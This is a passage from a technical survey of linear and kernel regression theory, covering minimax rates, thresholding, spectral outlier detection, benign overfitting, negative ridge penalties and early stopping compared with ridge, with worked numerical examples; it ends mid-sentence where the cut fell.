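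Now let m components each be 0 or σ/√n, independently and with equal probability. With independent noise, the average z_k carries no information about θ_i when k differs from i, so the errors add up to at least a constant times mσ²/n. Johnstone applies this to classes of targets, since a class that contains all 2^m combinations has a worst-case error at least this large. The class of targets with θ_i² ≤ i^−(2r+1) contains all combinations of the first i* components, so no method can guarantee an error below a constant times i*σ²/n for every target in the class. This bound matches the benchmark up to a constant, so the best possible worst-case error for the class falls at the rate n^(−2r/(2r+1)), called the minimax rate.

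The pattern holds whenever each coefficient has its own limit, so that the possible targets form a box. According to *On the minimax rate of the Gaussian sequence model* (2022), the minimax rate is set by the number of components k at which the error from estimating k of them, kσ²/n, balances the total signal that the limits allow in the others. Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990), in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications*, made this case more useful with the heuristic that a class of targets is as hard to estimate as the hardest box inside it.

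For kernels, such a class is usually defined by assuming λ_i = i^−α and bounding Σθ_i²/λ_i^s, where s measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel. The optimal rate is n^(−sα/(sα+1)), which matches the rate above when sα = 2r. Li and Lin (2024) point out in *Improving Adaptivity via Over-Parameterization in Sequence Models* that two kernels with the same eigenfunctions in the same order have the same optimal rate for a given target, since a larger α comes with a smaller s. The optimal rate therefore does not depend on how steeply the eigenvalues fall, although the harm from interpolating does.

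### The price of not knowing which components carry signal

The benchmark presupposes that one knows which components to keep. Kernel methods with fixed eigenvalues take the order of the eigenvalues as their guide. Huang and colleagues measure how good a guide this is with the effective span dimension, the smallest k for which

Σ_{i>k} θ_i² ≤ kσ²/n,

with the components in order of decreasing eigenvalue. If one keeps the first few components and drops the rest, the excess risk at the best cutoff lies between (k − 1)σ²/n and 2kσ²/n. Huang and colleagues also prove that over all targets whose effective span dimension is at most K, no method of any kind can guarantee an error below a constant times Kσ²/n.

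In the example with θ_i² = i^−3 and 1,000 samples, the effective span dimension is 8, which puts the best cutoff's error between 0.007 and 0.016. The signals and the eigenvalues both decrease there, so the order of the eigenvalues is a good guide to where the signal is. It is a poor guide when the signals are scattered. Ten coefficients of size 1 at positions 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 have an effective span dimension of 100. A cutoff that reaches the last signal also admits 90 components of pure noise, so the error is 0.1, compared with 0.01 if the ten signals came first. More generally, Li and Lin let the i-th largest coefficient have a squared size of i^−(2r+1) but sit at position i^q. Gradient descent with fixed eigenvalues and the best stopping time then reaches a rate of n^(−2r/(2r+q)). With r = 1 and q = 2 that is n^(−1/2), against n^(−2/3) with the eigenvalues in the right order.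 Methods that learn the eigenvalues during training are meant to close this gap.

One can also ignore the eigenvalues and look at the sizes of the z_i. With p components of pure Gaussian noise, the largest |z_i| is around √(2 ln p) times σ/√n. For p = 1,000 this factor is 3.7. A cutoff at one noise standard deviation would admit 317 of the 1,000 noise components on average, while a cutoff at 3.7 standard deviations admits 0.2. Soft thresholding sets every z_i below the cutoff to zero and moves the others toward zero by the same amount. Johnstone gives a bound on its excess risk that holds for every target:

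excess risk ≤ (2 ln p + 1) · [σ²/n + Σ_i min(θ_i², σ²/n)].

For 1,000 components, the factor is about 15. Johnstone also shows that no method can improve on a factor of 2 ln p in the worst case as the number of components, p, grows.

A rare signal of moderate size looks like one of the extreme values that noise produces anyway. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 components carry a signal of 2.5 noise standard deviations, the rest carry none, and one component shows a value of exactly 2.5. This value is 23 times as likely under a signal as under noise, but there are 99 noise components for every signal, so the probability that the component is noise is still 81%. The best estimate of its coefficient is about 0.5 standard deviations. If the component does carry a signal, this estimate loses most of it, while someone who knew which components carried signals would have kept the full value.

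*Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (2021) gives a precise threshold for separating signals from noise when s of p components are signals and s is much smaller than p. The threshold is √(2 ln(p/s)) noise standard deviations, which is 3.0 for 10 signals among 1,000. In the limit of many components, even the best rule has a combined rate of false discoveries and missed signals of 1/2 when signals are exactly this size. The combined rate falls to 2% for signals two standard deviations larger and rises to 84% for signals one standard deviation smaller.

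A target with a clear gap avoids most of this penalty. For example, with σ = 1 and n = 1,000, ten coefficients of size 1 are each 32 noise standard deviations from zero. Hard thresholding, which keeps every value above the cutoff unchanged, recovers all ten wherever they are. The few noise values above the cutoff add about 0.003, so the excess risk is 0.013 against a benchmark of 0.010. The logarithm comes from signals between about one and four noise standard deviations, which a target without a gap always has.

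In *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model*, Li and Lin (2025) prove a similar separation directly for kernel regression, without going through the sequence model. Their method, which also learns the eigenvalues, reliably picks out coefficients above a constant times ln n/√n and barely amplifies those below 1/√n, provided the starting eigenvalue is small. Their guarantee does not cover coefficients between these two thresholds. In their earlier paper, they say the corresponding range exists because signal and noise cannot be told apart there. If θ_i² = i^−3, n = 1,000 and the constant is 1, only the first two components lie above the upper threshold, and components 3 to 10 lie in the range between the two.

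Components that are individually borderline can still be useful as a group. Suppose 100 components each have θ_i = σ/√n. Keeping all of them gives an expected squared error of 100σ²/n, and so does dropping all of them. Multiplying every z_i by 1/2 reduces the error to 50σ²/n. The right factor depends on the total signal in the group, which one can estimate from Σz_i² far more accurately than any single coefficient. The James–Stein estimator does this, and the inequality that Johnstone quotes bounds its expected squared error here by 51.5σ²/n. It is thus best to fit borderline components partly, in agreement with the formula L_i = v_i/(v_i + q).

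### The detection threshold in a noisy spectrum

So far the eigenvector directions have been known, and the question was which of them carry signal. If the direction itself is unknown, a weak signal can be present without leaving any visible trace in the eigenvalues of a noisy matrix. Take a symmetric N × N matrix W of Gaussian noise whose off-diagonal entries have variance s²/N. When N is large, its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2s to 2s, which random matrix theorists call the bulk. Add a signal of strength a along a unit vector v, so that the matrix becomes W + a·vvᵀ. An eigenvalue ξ outside the bulk, with eigenvector u, must satisfy

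u = a(vᵀu)(ξI − W)⁻¹v.

Multiplying by vᵀ and dividing by vᵀu gives

1 = a · vᵀ(ξI − W)⁻¹v.

Because v is independent of W, the last factor is close to the average of 1/(ξ − w) over all eigenvalues w of W. For ξ above the bulk, this average is largest at the edge ξ = 2s, where it equals 1/s. If a is below s, the equation has no solution, so no eigenvalue leaves the bulk. If a is above s, an outlier appears at ξ = a + s²/a, and the squared overlap of its eigenvector with v is 1 − s²/a². At a = 2s, the outlier is at 2.5s and the squared overlap is 0.75. At a = 1.1s, the outlier is at 2.01s, barely outside the bulk, and the squared overlap is 0.17.

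This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who established it for sample covariance matrices in 2005. For n samples of p coordinates with unit noise variance, a direction needs an extra variance of more than √(p/n) to produce an outlier. With 1,000 coordinates and 4,000 samples, the threshold is 0.5.

A signal must be much stronger to be detected when its direction is unknown than when it is known to lie along one of N given components. Take N = 500. If v is known, the noise in vᵀ(W + a·vvᵀ)v has a standard deviation of only s√(2/N), or 0.06s. If v is one of the 500 coordinate axes, a must exceed the largest of 500 such noise values, which is about 0.22s. If v can point anywhere, the signal is not visible in the spectrum until a reaches s.

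### A signal that appears and vanishes

The noise in a model changes during training, so the threshold changes too. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, work this out for a linear model that maps N inputs to N outputs. The true map is a single direction of strength a, the labels are noisy, and the weights start at random values. Half of the input directions have a singular value of 1 in the training data and the other half have 0.1. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, learns a direction at a speed proportional to the square of its singular value, so the second half takes a hundred times as long to learn.

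Coeurdoux and colleagues follow the eigenvalues of the weight matrix plus its transpose. Early in training, the random initial weights hide the signal. As the fast directions lose their initial values and learn the true map, an outlier separates from the bulk. Then the slow directions begin to fit the labels. An input direction with a singular value of 0.1 needs coefficients ten times as large as one with a singular value of 1 to fit the same noise, so the bulk widens and may absorb the outlier again, as it does in their simulations with N = 500 and a = 6.

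They conjecture that the outlier either never appears, appears and stays, or appears and then vanishes, but they have not proved that the critical strength always follows one of these patterns over time. When all directions have nearly the same singular value, the critical strength only falls during training, so an outlier that has appeared does not vanish. In the two-speed model, the lowest critical strength at any time is 1.69 with as many samples as inputs and about 41 with one sample per hundred inputs. A signal weaker than this minimum is not visible at any stopping time.

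The pattern also occurs with more than two speeds. Coeurdoux and colleagues simulated inputs whose covariance eigenvalues follow a power-law distribution between 0.1 and 5. A signal of strength 10 stayed detectable, signals of strength 2 and 3 appeared and then vanished, and signals of strength 1 or less never appeared. In a two-layer tanh network, an outlier aligned with the true direction entered and left the spectra of both layers at the same time. In a small attention model, only one of the three weight matrices behaved this way. Another matrix had outliers perpendicular to the true direction, so an outlier alone is not evidence that a network has learned the signal.

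The damage to predictions is also smaller than the disappearance of an outlier from the weights suggests. At the end of training, the fitted noise adds the same amount to the excess risk along every direction, as in ordinary least squares. The slow half of the directions therefore does no more harm than the fast half, although it accounts for most of the bulk's width. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the link between the overlap and the test error to future work.

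## When the small directions absorb signal as well as noise

The long tail of small eigenvalues that keeps fitted noise from affecting predictions can also weaken the signal. If the tail's total variance is too large, an interpolating model shrinks the signal toward zero and predicts badly, even when the fitted noise adds little to test error.

The table compares three tails, each with 10,000 components of equal eigenvalue. As before, there are 100 samples and a head of 10 components with eigenvalue 1. Both effective ranks of each tail are 10,000, so the variance theorem of Bartlett and colleagues does not indicate a problem with any of them.

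| Tail eigenvalue | κ | Head signal variance missed | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 1% | 0.10σ² |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 26% | 0.034σ² |
| 0.1 | 9.99 | 83% | 0.011σ² |

With the heaviest tail, noise adds about one-ninth as much test error as with the lightest, but the model misses most of the signal. This spectrum's r_0 is 1,010, well above the 150 required by the rule for k* with b = 1.5, so k* is 0 and the spectrum no longer has a head.

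### The bias bound

Tsigler and Bartlett bound this loss coefficient by coefficient. Here θ_i is again the coefficient of x_i, so the signal variance along component i is λ_iθ_i². As before, T_k is the total variance of the tail, Σ_{i>k}λ_i. With high probability,

bias ≤ c · [Σ_{i>k} λ_iθ_i² + ((δ + T_k)/n)² · Σ_{i≤k} θ_i²/λ_i].

The first sum is all the signal variance in the tail, which the model may lose entirely. The second is the loss from shrinking the head, which matches the shrinkage loss of ridge regression on the head alone with a penalty of δ + T_k.

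The risk formula gives the same result. When the tail is long, κ is close to (δ + T_k)/n, so the missed share (1 − L_i)² is nearly 1 in the tail and about κ²/λ_i² in the head.

The earlier bound of Bartlett and colleagues contains only ‖θ‖² and λ_1, so it gives the same value wherever the signal lies. With the lightest tail in the table and a target of size 1 on the first component, it gives 0.45 before constants, while the new bound gives 0.01.

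Like the variance bound for dependent features, the bias bound requires the eigenvalues of A_k + δI to lie within a constant factor of each other. Tsigler and Bartlett also prove a lower bound that matches the bias bound up to a constant, assuming that the target's coefficients have random signs and that the components are interchangeable once rescaled to variance 1. Improving on it by more than a constant factor would therefore require specific knowledge of how those signs relate to the data.

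### When the best ridge is negative

The shrinkage depends on the penalty δ and the tail variance T_k only through their sum, so a negative δ can cancel part of the shrinkage caused by the tail. The formula θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹y still works for negative δ as long as every eigenvalue of XXᵀ + δI is positive. It no longer minimizes a penalized training error, because that objective has no minimum when the penalty is negative.

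Lowering δ always raises the variance, so a negative ridge pays off only if shrinkage is the main source of error. Let S be the second term of the bias bound at δ = 0, without the constant. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the best ridge is negative, with high probability, if S exceeds each of the following by a large enough constant factor:

- σ²k/n and σ²n/R_k, the two parts of the variance;
- Σ_{i>k}λ_iθ_i², the signal in the tail.

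The effective rank must also jump at k, from below a constant multiple of n to far above it. Reducing the shrinkage by more than a constant factor requires δ close to −T_k. The eigenvalues of the tail's contribution to XXᵀ must therefore cluster tightly around T_k, or adding δ would make some of them negative. The proof assumes independent components and random signs, and Tsigler and Bartlett do not know whether the conditions are necessary.

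For the tail with eigenvalue 0.01, if each of the ten head coefficients is 1 and σ² is 1, the risk formula gives an excess risk of 2.7 without a ridge. The best ridge is about −74, which cancels about three quarters of the tail's total variance of 100 and lowers the excess risk to 0.8.

### Good predictors that misfit their training data

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a model with no label noise, which isolates the shrinkage. The inputs have one strong component, the spike, with variance γ > 1, and d nuisance components with variance 1. The label is the spike coordinate divided by √γ, so it has variance 1, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Perfect prediction is possible, but the learner does not know which direction is the spike.

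Start with a single training input x whose spike coordinate is √γ and whose nuisance part has squared length d. Its label is 1. Gradient descent from zero can only return a multiple of this input, θ̂ = ηx, and the two errors are

training error = ((γ + d)η − 1)²,

test error = (γη − 1)² + dη².

The test error is smallest at η = γ/(γ² + d), where it equals d/(γ² + d). With γ = 100 and d = 1,000, that is 0.09. But this predictor returns 10 instead of 1 at the training input, so its training error is 81. The interpolator, which uses η = 1/(γ + d), fits the label exactly but recovers only one eleventh of the spike coefficient, and its test error is 0.83.

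The mismatch arises because the nuisance part of the training input is multiplied by itself when the rule is applied to that input, but not when it is applied to a new one. Ranade and Sahai explain this with noisy sensors. Suppose 1,000 sensors respond to one quantity, each with its own unknown sensitivity. The average squared sensitivity is 1 and the noise variance is 9. The training example is one set of readings taken when the quantity was known to be 1. We can estimate the quantity from new readings by multiplying each one by the same sensor's old reading and averaging the products. The old and new noise are independent, so their products average out, and the expected squared error is about 0.1. Applied to the old readings, the rule multiplies each noise value by itself and returns about 10 instead of 1. Rescaling the rule to return 1 on the old readings would shrink every new estimate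 to about a tenth of its proper size.

With n training inputs, the best predictor of this kind is a multiple of their average. Its test error is d/(d + γ²n), and the interpolator's test error is d(d + n)/(d + γn)². The best predictor therefore becomes useful once n is well above d/γ², but the interpolator becomes useful only once n is well above d/γ. For γ = 100 and d = 50,000, these thresholds are 5 and 500 samples.

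| n | Best test error | Its training error | Interpolator's test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 2,450 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 613 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 22 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.96 | 0.2525 |

The interpolator needs 500 samples to reach an error of 0.2525, which the best predictor reaches with about 15.

Between the thresholds, any weighted sum of training inputs that predicts well must fit the training labels worse than predicting zero. To reach a small test error, the predictor must recover nearly the whole spike coefficient. Its prediction at a training input is then about 1 + d/(γn) on average, which is far above 1 when n is far below d/γ. With 100 samples, any such predictor with a test error of at most 0.25 has a training error of at least 4.

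Adding a component outside the span of the training inputs would not help. It leaves the training predictions unchanged, and the data fit equally well with two mirror-image spike directions. If the component lowers the test error for one direction, it raises the error for the other by more. Ranade and Sahai use this argument to extend the result to all learned linear predictors, on average over the possible directions, but they also show that nonlinear methods can avoid the misfit.

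Stochastic gradient descent, a standard algorithm that updates the coefficients on one example at a time, can reach the region where test error is low and training error is high. After a single pass over 100 examples with a step size of 0.0002, its test error is 0.067 and its training error is about 24. Further passes over the same examples at that step size increase both errors.

In this simplified design, every training input has the same spike coordinate, and the nuisance parts have equal lengths and are exactly perpendicular to each other, which requires n ≤ d. Only the test inputs are random. In this geometry, multiplying the interpolator by a constant is equivalent to using a ridge, and the best ridge is −d(1 − 1/γ). In the example above, this is −49,500, which cancels 99% of the nuisance variance.

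Random Gaussian inputs give nearly the same interpolation error. For the same eigenvalues, the risk formula gives 0.250 at 500 samples and 0.70 at 100. The negative ridge helps less with these inputs because the eigenvalues of the nuisance part of XXᵀ vary. At 100 samples they range from about 45,600 to 54,600, so δ cannot go below about −45,600, and the best ridge leaves an error of 0.11. Multiplying the interpolator by a constant avoids this limit and reduces the error to about 0.05. Ranade and Sahai report that both the gap between the thresholds and the forced misfit persist when training and test data come from the same Gaussian distribution.

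### Why classification is more forgiving

Multiplying a predictor by a positive constant never changes the sign of its output, so shrinkage alone costs a classifier nothing. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, separate the two effects. Suppose the target lies along one component and has variance 1. Survival, SU, is the fraction of its coefficient that the fit retains. Contamination, CN, is the standard deviation that all the other components add to the prediction at a new input. The excess risk for squared error is

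(1 − SU)² + CN².

For Gaussian inputs, the prediction is SU·g + CN·g′, where g is the true value and g′ is an independent Gaussian variable. Its sign is wrong with probability

(1/π) · arctan(CN/SU).

Regression therefore needs survival near 1 and contamination near 0, while classification only needs contamination to be small relative to survival.

In the single-spike model, the ratio of contamination to survival, CN/SU, is √(d/(γ²n)) for both the interpolator and the best predictor, because one is a multiple of the other. With 100 samples, γ = 100 and d = 50,000, the interpolator has a survival of 0.17 and a contamination of 0.037, while the best predictor has 0.95 and 0.21. The interpolator's squared error is 0.70 and the best predictor's is 0.048, but both predict the wrong sign 7% of the time. Classification by interpolation therefore works once n is well above d/γ², at a much smaller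 n than regression needs.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that classification can succeed where regression fails, using random Gaussian data whose eigenvalues take two values, with the target in the directions that have the larger one. The minimum-norm interpolator fits labels of +1 and −1 exactly. Depending on the gap between the two eigenvalues and the number of components, it succeeds at both regression and classification, at classification only, or at neither. Their spectra always have far more small components than samples, so fitting the noise is not harmful, and large regression errors come mainly from shrinkage.

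The loss used in training can make little difference. Logistic loss leads gradient descent to the max-margin predictor, which usually depends only on the training points nearest the boundary, called support vectors. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, with enough components, every training point becomes a support vector, so the max-margin predictor equals the minimum-norm interpolator of the ±1 labels. For equal eigenvalues, p > 10n ln n + n − 1 is enough, or about 4,700 components for 100 samples. In their simulations, every point also became a support vector well outside the range the proof covers.

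The advantage of classification narrows as the number of classes grows. *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* (2022) finds that with K classes, survival shrinks like 1/K but contamination only like 1/√K. The ratio of survival to contamination therefore halves when the number of classes quadruples.

### Where label noise still breaks classification

Wrong labels add to the contamination, and classification tolerates them only if the tail is long enough to dilute it. Shamir's results on flipped labels assume an extremely high-dimensional tail. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, consider mild overparameterization, where the ratio of parameters to samples, r = p/n, is a constant greater than 1. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds with equal variance in every direction, centred at μ and −μ. The length of μ is at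 least a constant times √(ln n) standard deviations.

With correct labels, the error of the max-margin predictor falls at least as fast as a power of 1/n. If each training label is wrong with probability f, its error on correctly labelled test data is, with high probability, at least

min{Φ(−2), (f/(cr)) · e^(−cr/f)}

for every n, where Φ(−2) is about 0.023 and c is an unspecified constant. More data of the same kind cannot push the error below this value, although some classifier from earlier in training does have an error that tends to zero. The bound itself may be minute. If c were 1, it would be about 0.001 for r = 2 and f = 0.4, but only about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ for r = 10 and f = 0.2. The theorem thus rules out benign overfitting without showing that the damage is large.

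Wen and colleagues randomly changed between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, for 200 epochs. Validation accuracy rose and then fell during training, more sharply at higher noise levels. With 20% of the labels changed, making a similar network up to four times as wide raised its final accuracy but left its best accuracy during training about the same. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but they note that it is unclear how the parameter count of a linear model relates to that of a network.

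### Targets aligned with the spike or dependent on the bulk

A stronger spike should make a target along it easier to learn. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, report that it can first make the error grow without limit. Their inputs have variance 1 in every direction, which they call the bulk, plus an additional variance γ along the spike. The target coefficients form a vector of length 1. If this vector points along the spike and the labels contain no noise, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to

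(1 − n/p) · (1 + γ)/(1 + γn/p)²

as n and p grow in a fixed ratio. With 100 times as many parameters as samples, this gives:

| γ | Variance of the target | Excess risk | Excess risk / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 101 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |

Li and Sonthalia let p/n grow and call the overfitting tempered if γ stays constant, catastrophic if γ grows more slowly than (p/n)², and benign if it grows faster. The catastrophic case depends on the scale of the labels, because the coefficient vector keeps its length and the variance of the target, 1 + γ, grows with the spike. The excess risk divided by that variance only falls as the spike strengthens, and the model never does worse than predicting zero. A target perpendicular to the spike has variance 1, and the interpolator fails to capture a fraction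 1 − n/p of it, as expected from the bias bound for signal in the tail.

They also consider labels that depend on the spike and the bulk with different weights, α_Z and α_A. The input contains only the sum of the two parts, so a learner cannot tell them apart along the spike direction. They find that overfitting can then be benign only if the weights change between training and test data. For a target along a very strong spike, the excess risk tends to (α_Z − α_A)², which is 0.01 for weights of 1.1 and 1.

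For Gaussian inputs, even the best possible predictor from x has this remaining error, because the bulk part of the label acts as noise once a strong spike hides it. Interpolation therefore does not cause the remainder. Li and Sonthalia subtract only σ² from the test error, so they count the remainder as excess risk. It also explains their finding that a target along the spike can be harder to learn than a perpendicular one. When the spike's variance is p times that of the bulk and p/n is large, the perpendicular target leaves an error of α_A², and the aligned target leaves more once α_Z exceeds 2α_A.

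A change in α_Z between training and test data does more harm, because the model then has the wrong coefficient on the spike and its test error grows in proportion to the spike's variance.

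## Training time: early stopping, ridge and interpolation compared

Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm interpolator only at the end of training. Stopping earlier gives a predictor that has fitted less of both the noise and the signal. Ridge regression follows a second path from zero to the same interpolator as the penalty falls. The eigenvalues and the target determine whether either path includes a predictor with lower test error than the interpolator.

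### Spectral filters

Take gradient flow and scale time so that θ̂ changes at the rate Xᵀ(y − Xθ̂)/n. Let u be a unit eigenvector of the sample covariance XᵀX/n and s its eigenvalue, the variance of the training inputs along u. Write c for the coefficient u·θ̂ and h for u·Xᵀy/n. Multiplying the update by u gives an equation for each direction separately:

dc/dt = h − sc, with c = 0 at the start.

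Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, gradient flow started from zero has the coefficient c = (h/s)(1 − e^(−ts)) at time t. The interpolator's coefficient is the limit h/s, so the flow has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of it by time t. Ridge regression with penalty δ satisfies (s + δ/n)c = h, so it fits a fraction s/(s + δ/n), which becomes s/(s + 1/t) when δ = n/t.

These two fractions, as functions of s, are the spectral filters of the two methods. A filter treats signal and noise in the same direction alike, so it can separate them only by acting differently on different directions. At t = 10 the filters are:

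| Sample eigenvalue s | Gradient flow | Ridge with δ = n/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

In the small directions, which hold mostly noise, ridge and gradient flow fit almost the same amount. In the large directions, ridge leaves 9% of each coefficient unfitted, which is 0.8% of the signal variance, while gradient flow leaves practically nothing. Gradient flow's disadvantage is in the directions between, near ts = 1.8, where it fits 30% more than the matching ridge, noise included.

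Gradient flow also acts as a ridge regression whose penalty depends on the direction, with s/(e^(ts) − 1) in place of δ/n. At t = 10 this penalty is 0.095 for s = 0.01, close to the 0.1 of the matching ridge, but only 0.000045 for s = 1.

A long tail raises the sample eigenvalues s. In the harmless example with 100 samples, 10 head components of eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 tail components of 0.001, the tail adds about 0.1 to s in every direction that the samples span. About 90 directions have s near 0.1, and the 10 head directions lie mostly between 0.6 and 1.8. By t = 10, the flow has fitted almost all of the labels' variation in the head directions and 63% in the others. It still misses about 1% of the head's signal variance, as the interpolator does, because part of the fit goes to the tail at every training time. A ridge of δ = 10 adds to the tail's shrinkage, raising κ from 0.11 to 0.22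 and the missed share to 3%. Early stopping or ridge could gain little here, since the noise in the tail adds only about 0.01σ² to the interpolator's error.

### Stopped training against a tuned ridge

On the training inputs, the excess risk along direction u is

s(u·θ)²(1 − g)² + (σ²/n)g²,

where g is the filter. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two methods with a pair of inequalities that hold for every x = ts ≥ 0:

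e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) and 1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.30·x/(1 + x).

By the first bound, gradient flow at time t never misses more signal than ridge with δ = n/t. By the second bound, it fits at most 1.30 times as much of the noise. Squaring 1.30 gives 1.69, so the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge at every t, for any target and inputs.

The argument is harder for new inputs because the eigenvectors of the training data differ from those of the true covariance Σ. Errors in different sample directions then interact, so the two methods can't be compared one direction at a time. Ali and colleagues proved the bound of 1.69 for new inputs only on average over random targets whose coefficients all have the same variance. In that setting, when both methods are tuned, the flow's risk is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's. In their simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 components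 of equal variance, the ratio was 1.0036.

In this setting, no other filter beats tuned ridge. Let τ² be the expected squared norm of such a random target. The best fraction to fit in a direction with sample eigenvalue s is then s/(s + δ*/n) with δ* = pσ²/τ², which is a ridge filter. Gradient flow at a given time can match it at only one positive value of s. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, prove that stopped gradient descent without a penalty is strictly worse than tuned ridge unless all nonzero sample eigenvalues are equal, apart from degenerate covariances. They also run gradient descent on the penalized objective. With the penalty δ* and a small enough step size, the test error falls at every iteration because each direction approaches its best fraction from below and never passes it, so stopping early gives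 a higher test error than running to convergence.

The ranking reverses when the target is concentrated in the head of the spectrum. The table gives the excess risk of both methods at their best settings in the sequence model with λ_i = i^−2 and σ = 1.

| Signal variance | n | Tuned ridge | Stopped gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| i^−3 in component i | 1,000 | 0.0123 | 0.0117 |
| i^−3 in component i | 1,000,000 | 0.000127 | 0.000122 |
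| 1 in component 1, none elsewhere | 1,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 |
| 1 in component 1, none elsewhere | 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0000026 |

For the first target, the choice between ridge and early stopping hardly matters. At 1,000 samples, the interpolator's excess risk is about 1.0, roughly eighty times that of either method. For the second target, the advantage of early stopping over ridge grows from a factor of 2.7 to 8. Ridge misses about (δ/n)² of the signal in component 1, while gradient flow misses e^(−2t). Ridge can make its share small only by lowering δ so far that it also fits noise in many later components. At a million samples, tuned ridge fits as much noise as 17 fully fitted components would, and the stopped flow fits as much as 2.4 would.

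Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. They assume a linear target, independent sub-Gaussian components, and a signal variance of at most a constant times σ². For every ridge penalty δ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge, averaged over random signs of the coefficients. To prove this, they derive the same kind of upper bound for gradient descent that Tsigler and Bartlett had found for ridge, with 1/t in place of δ/n. If ridge's variance is so large that its risk is of order σ², gradient descent satisfies the comparison without any training.

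The constant may be larger than 1.69, so the theorem doesn't contradict Stark and Steinberger's result that ridge does strictly better. The theorem compares rates, and stopped gradient descent can have a faster rate than ridge but not a slower one. Let ρ be the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel (the exponent s in the earlier minimax rates). For λ_i = i^−α, stopped gradient descent achieves the optimal rate for every ρ ≥ 0. Ridge achieves it only up to ρ = 2, after which its rate stays at n^(−2α/(2α+1)) however smooth the target is. Statisticians call this saturation. In the table's last two rows α is 2, and ridge's error falls at a rate of about n^(−4/5).

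### Using each example once

Gradient descent uses every example at every step. Wu and colleagues find that a single pass of stochastic gradient descent can outperform it no matter when gradient descent is stopped. In their example, one component has variance n^−0.9 and carries signal of variance 1, while at least n² tail components together have variance of about 1.

The tail imposes an implicit ridge of about 1/n, which is n^−0.1 times the signal component's eigenvalue. Gradient descent therefore misses a share of the signal of order n^−0.2 even if the labels contain no noise. At a million samples the interpolator misses about 4% of the signal. The one-pass method's excess risk is at most of order ln n/n.

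The reason is the mismatch between training and new inputs that Ranade and Sahai described. When the one-pass method processes an example, its coefficients contain nothing from that example's tail, so it corrects the error it would make on a new input. Gradient descent computes its errors on inputs whose tails it has already used. Those errors fall to zero, and training stops, while the head coefficient is still too small.

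The one-pass method's advantage over gradient descent disappears when the eigenvalues decay quickly and without gaps. Wu and colleagues require that, for every threshold below λ_1, the eigenvalues under the threshold add up to at most a constant times the product of the threshold and the number of eigenvalues above it. Power laws with α > 1 and exponential decay satisfy this condition, and gradient descent with a suitable stopping time is then never worse than the one-pass method by more than a constant factor. The spectra 1/(i ln^a i) and a spike with a long flat tail violate it. These are the spectra that make fitted noise harmless, so the one-pass method can outperform gradient descent by more than a constant factor only where benign overfitting is possible.

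Wu and colleagues consider only nonnegative ridge penalties and small, stable step sizes. They conjecture that gradient descent also matches a negative ridge penalty when it takes larger steps, which make the coefficients oscillate while the training error still falls.

### When the end of training is the best point

None of these comparisons settles whether interpolation can be the best choice for noisy labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) answer this question exactly for a family of kernels in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* Their work was prompted by image networks that did not benefit from early stopping.

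The n training inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, where n and d grow in a fixed ratio. A hidden direction w defines a linear rule, and g = w·x/√d is its value at x. Each training label is the sign of g with probability 1 − ε and a coin flip with probability ε. The test error is the share of new inputs on which the prediction and g have opposite signs.

The kernel is a function of the scaled dot product, K(x, x′) = k(x·x′/d). Two numbers describe it:

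μ₁² = k′(0) and μ⋆² = k(1) − k(0) − k′(0).

Different inputs have a scaled dot product of only about 1/√d, so k is nearly linear there. An input paired with itself has a scaled dot product of 1, where the higher-order part of k contributes fully. The kernel matrix of the training inputs is therefore close to

μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I,

plus a constant that has no effect on the limiting error. The linear part can learn the rule. The higher-order part behaves like the long, flat tails of the earlier sections: it gives each training input its own capacity to store a label and contributes almost nothing at new inputs.

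For the rest of this subsection, let s be an eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d, and let b = μ⋆²/μ₁². If training starts from zero, by time t it has fitted the fraction 1 − e^(−t(μ₁²s + μ⋆²)) of the labels along the corresponding eigenvector. The linear part carries a share s/(s + b) of that fit. Only this share reaches new inputs, so the filter that matters for test error is

F(s) = [s/(s + b)] · (1 − e^(−tμ₁²(s + b))).

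At the end of training, the model fits every label and F(s) = s/(s + b), so two kernels can interpolate the same labels and have different test errors.

Now split each label into a multiple of g and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, y = ag + ξ. The mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is √(2/π), so a = (1 − ε)√(2/π), and the remainder has variance 1 − a². It contains the coin flips and also the part of the sign function that is not linear in x. The ratio of noise to signal, seen by a linear predictor, is

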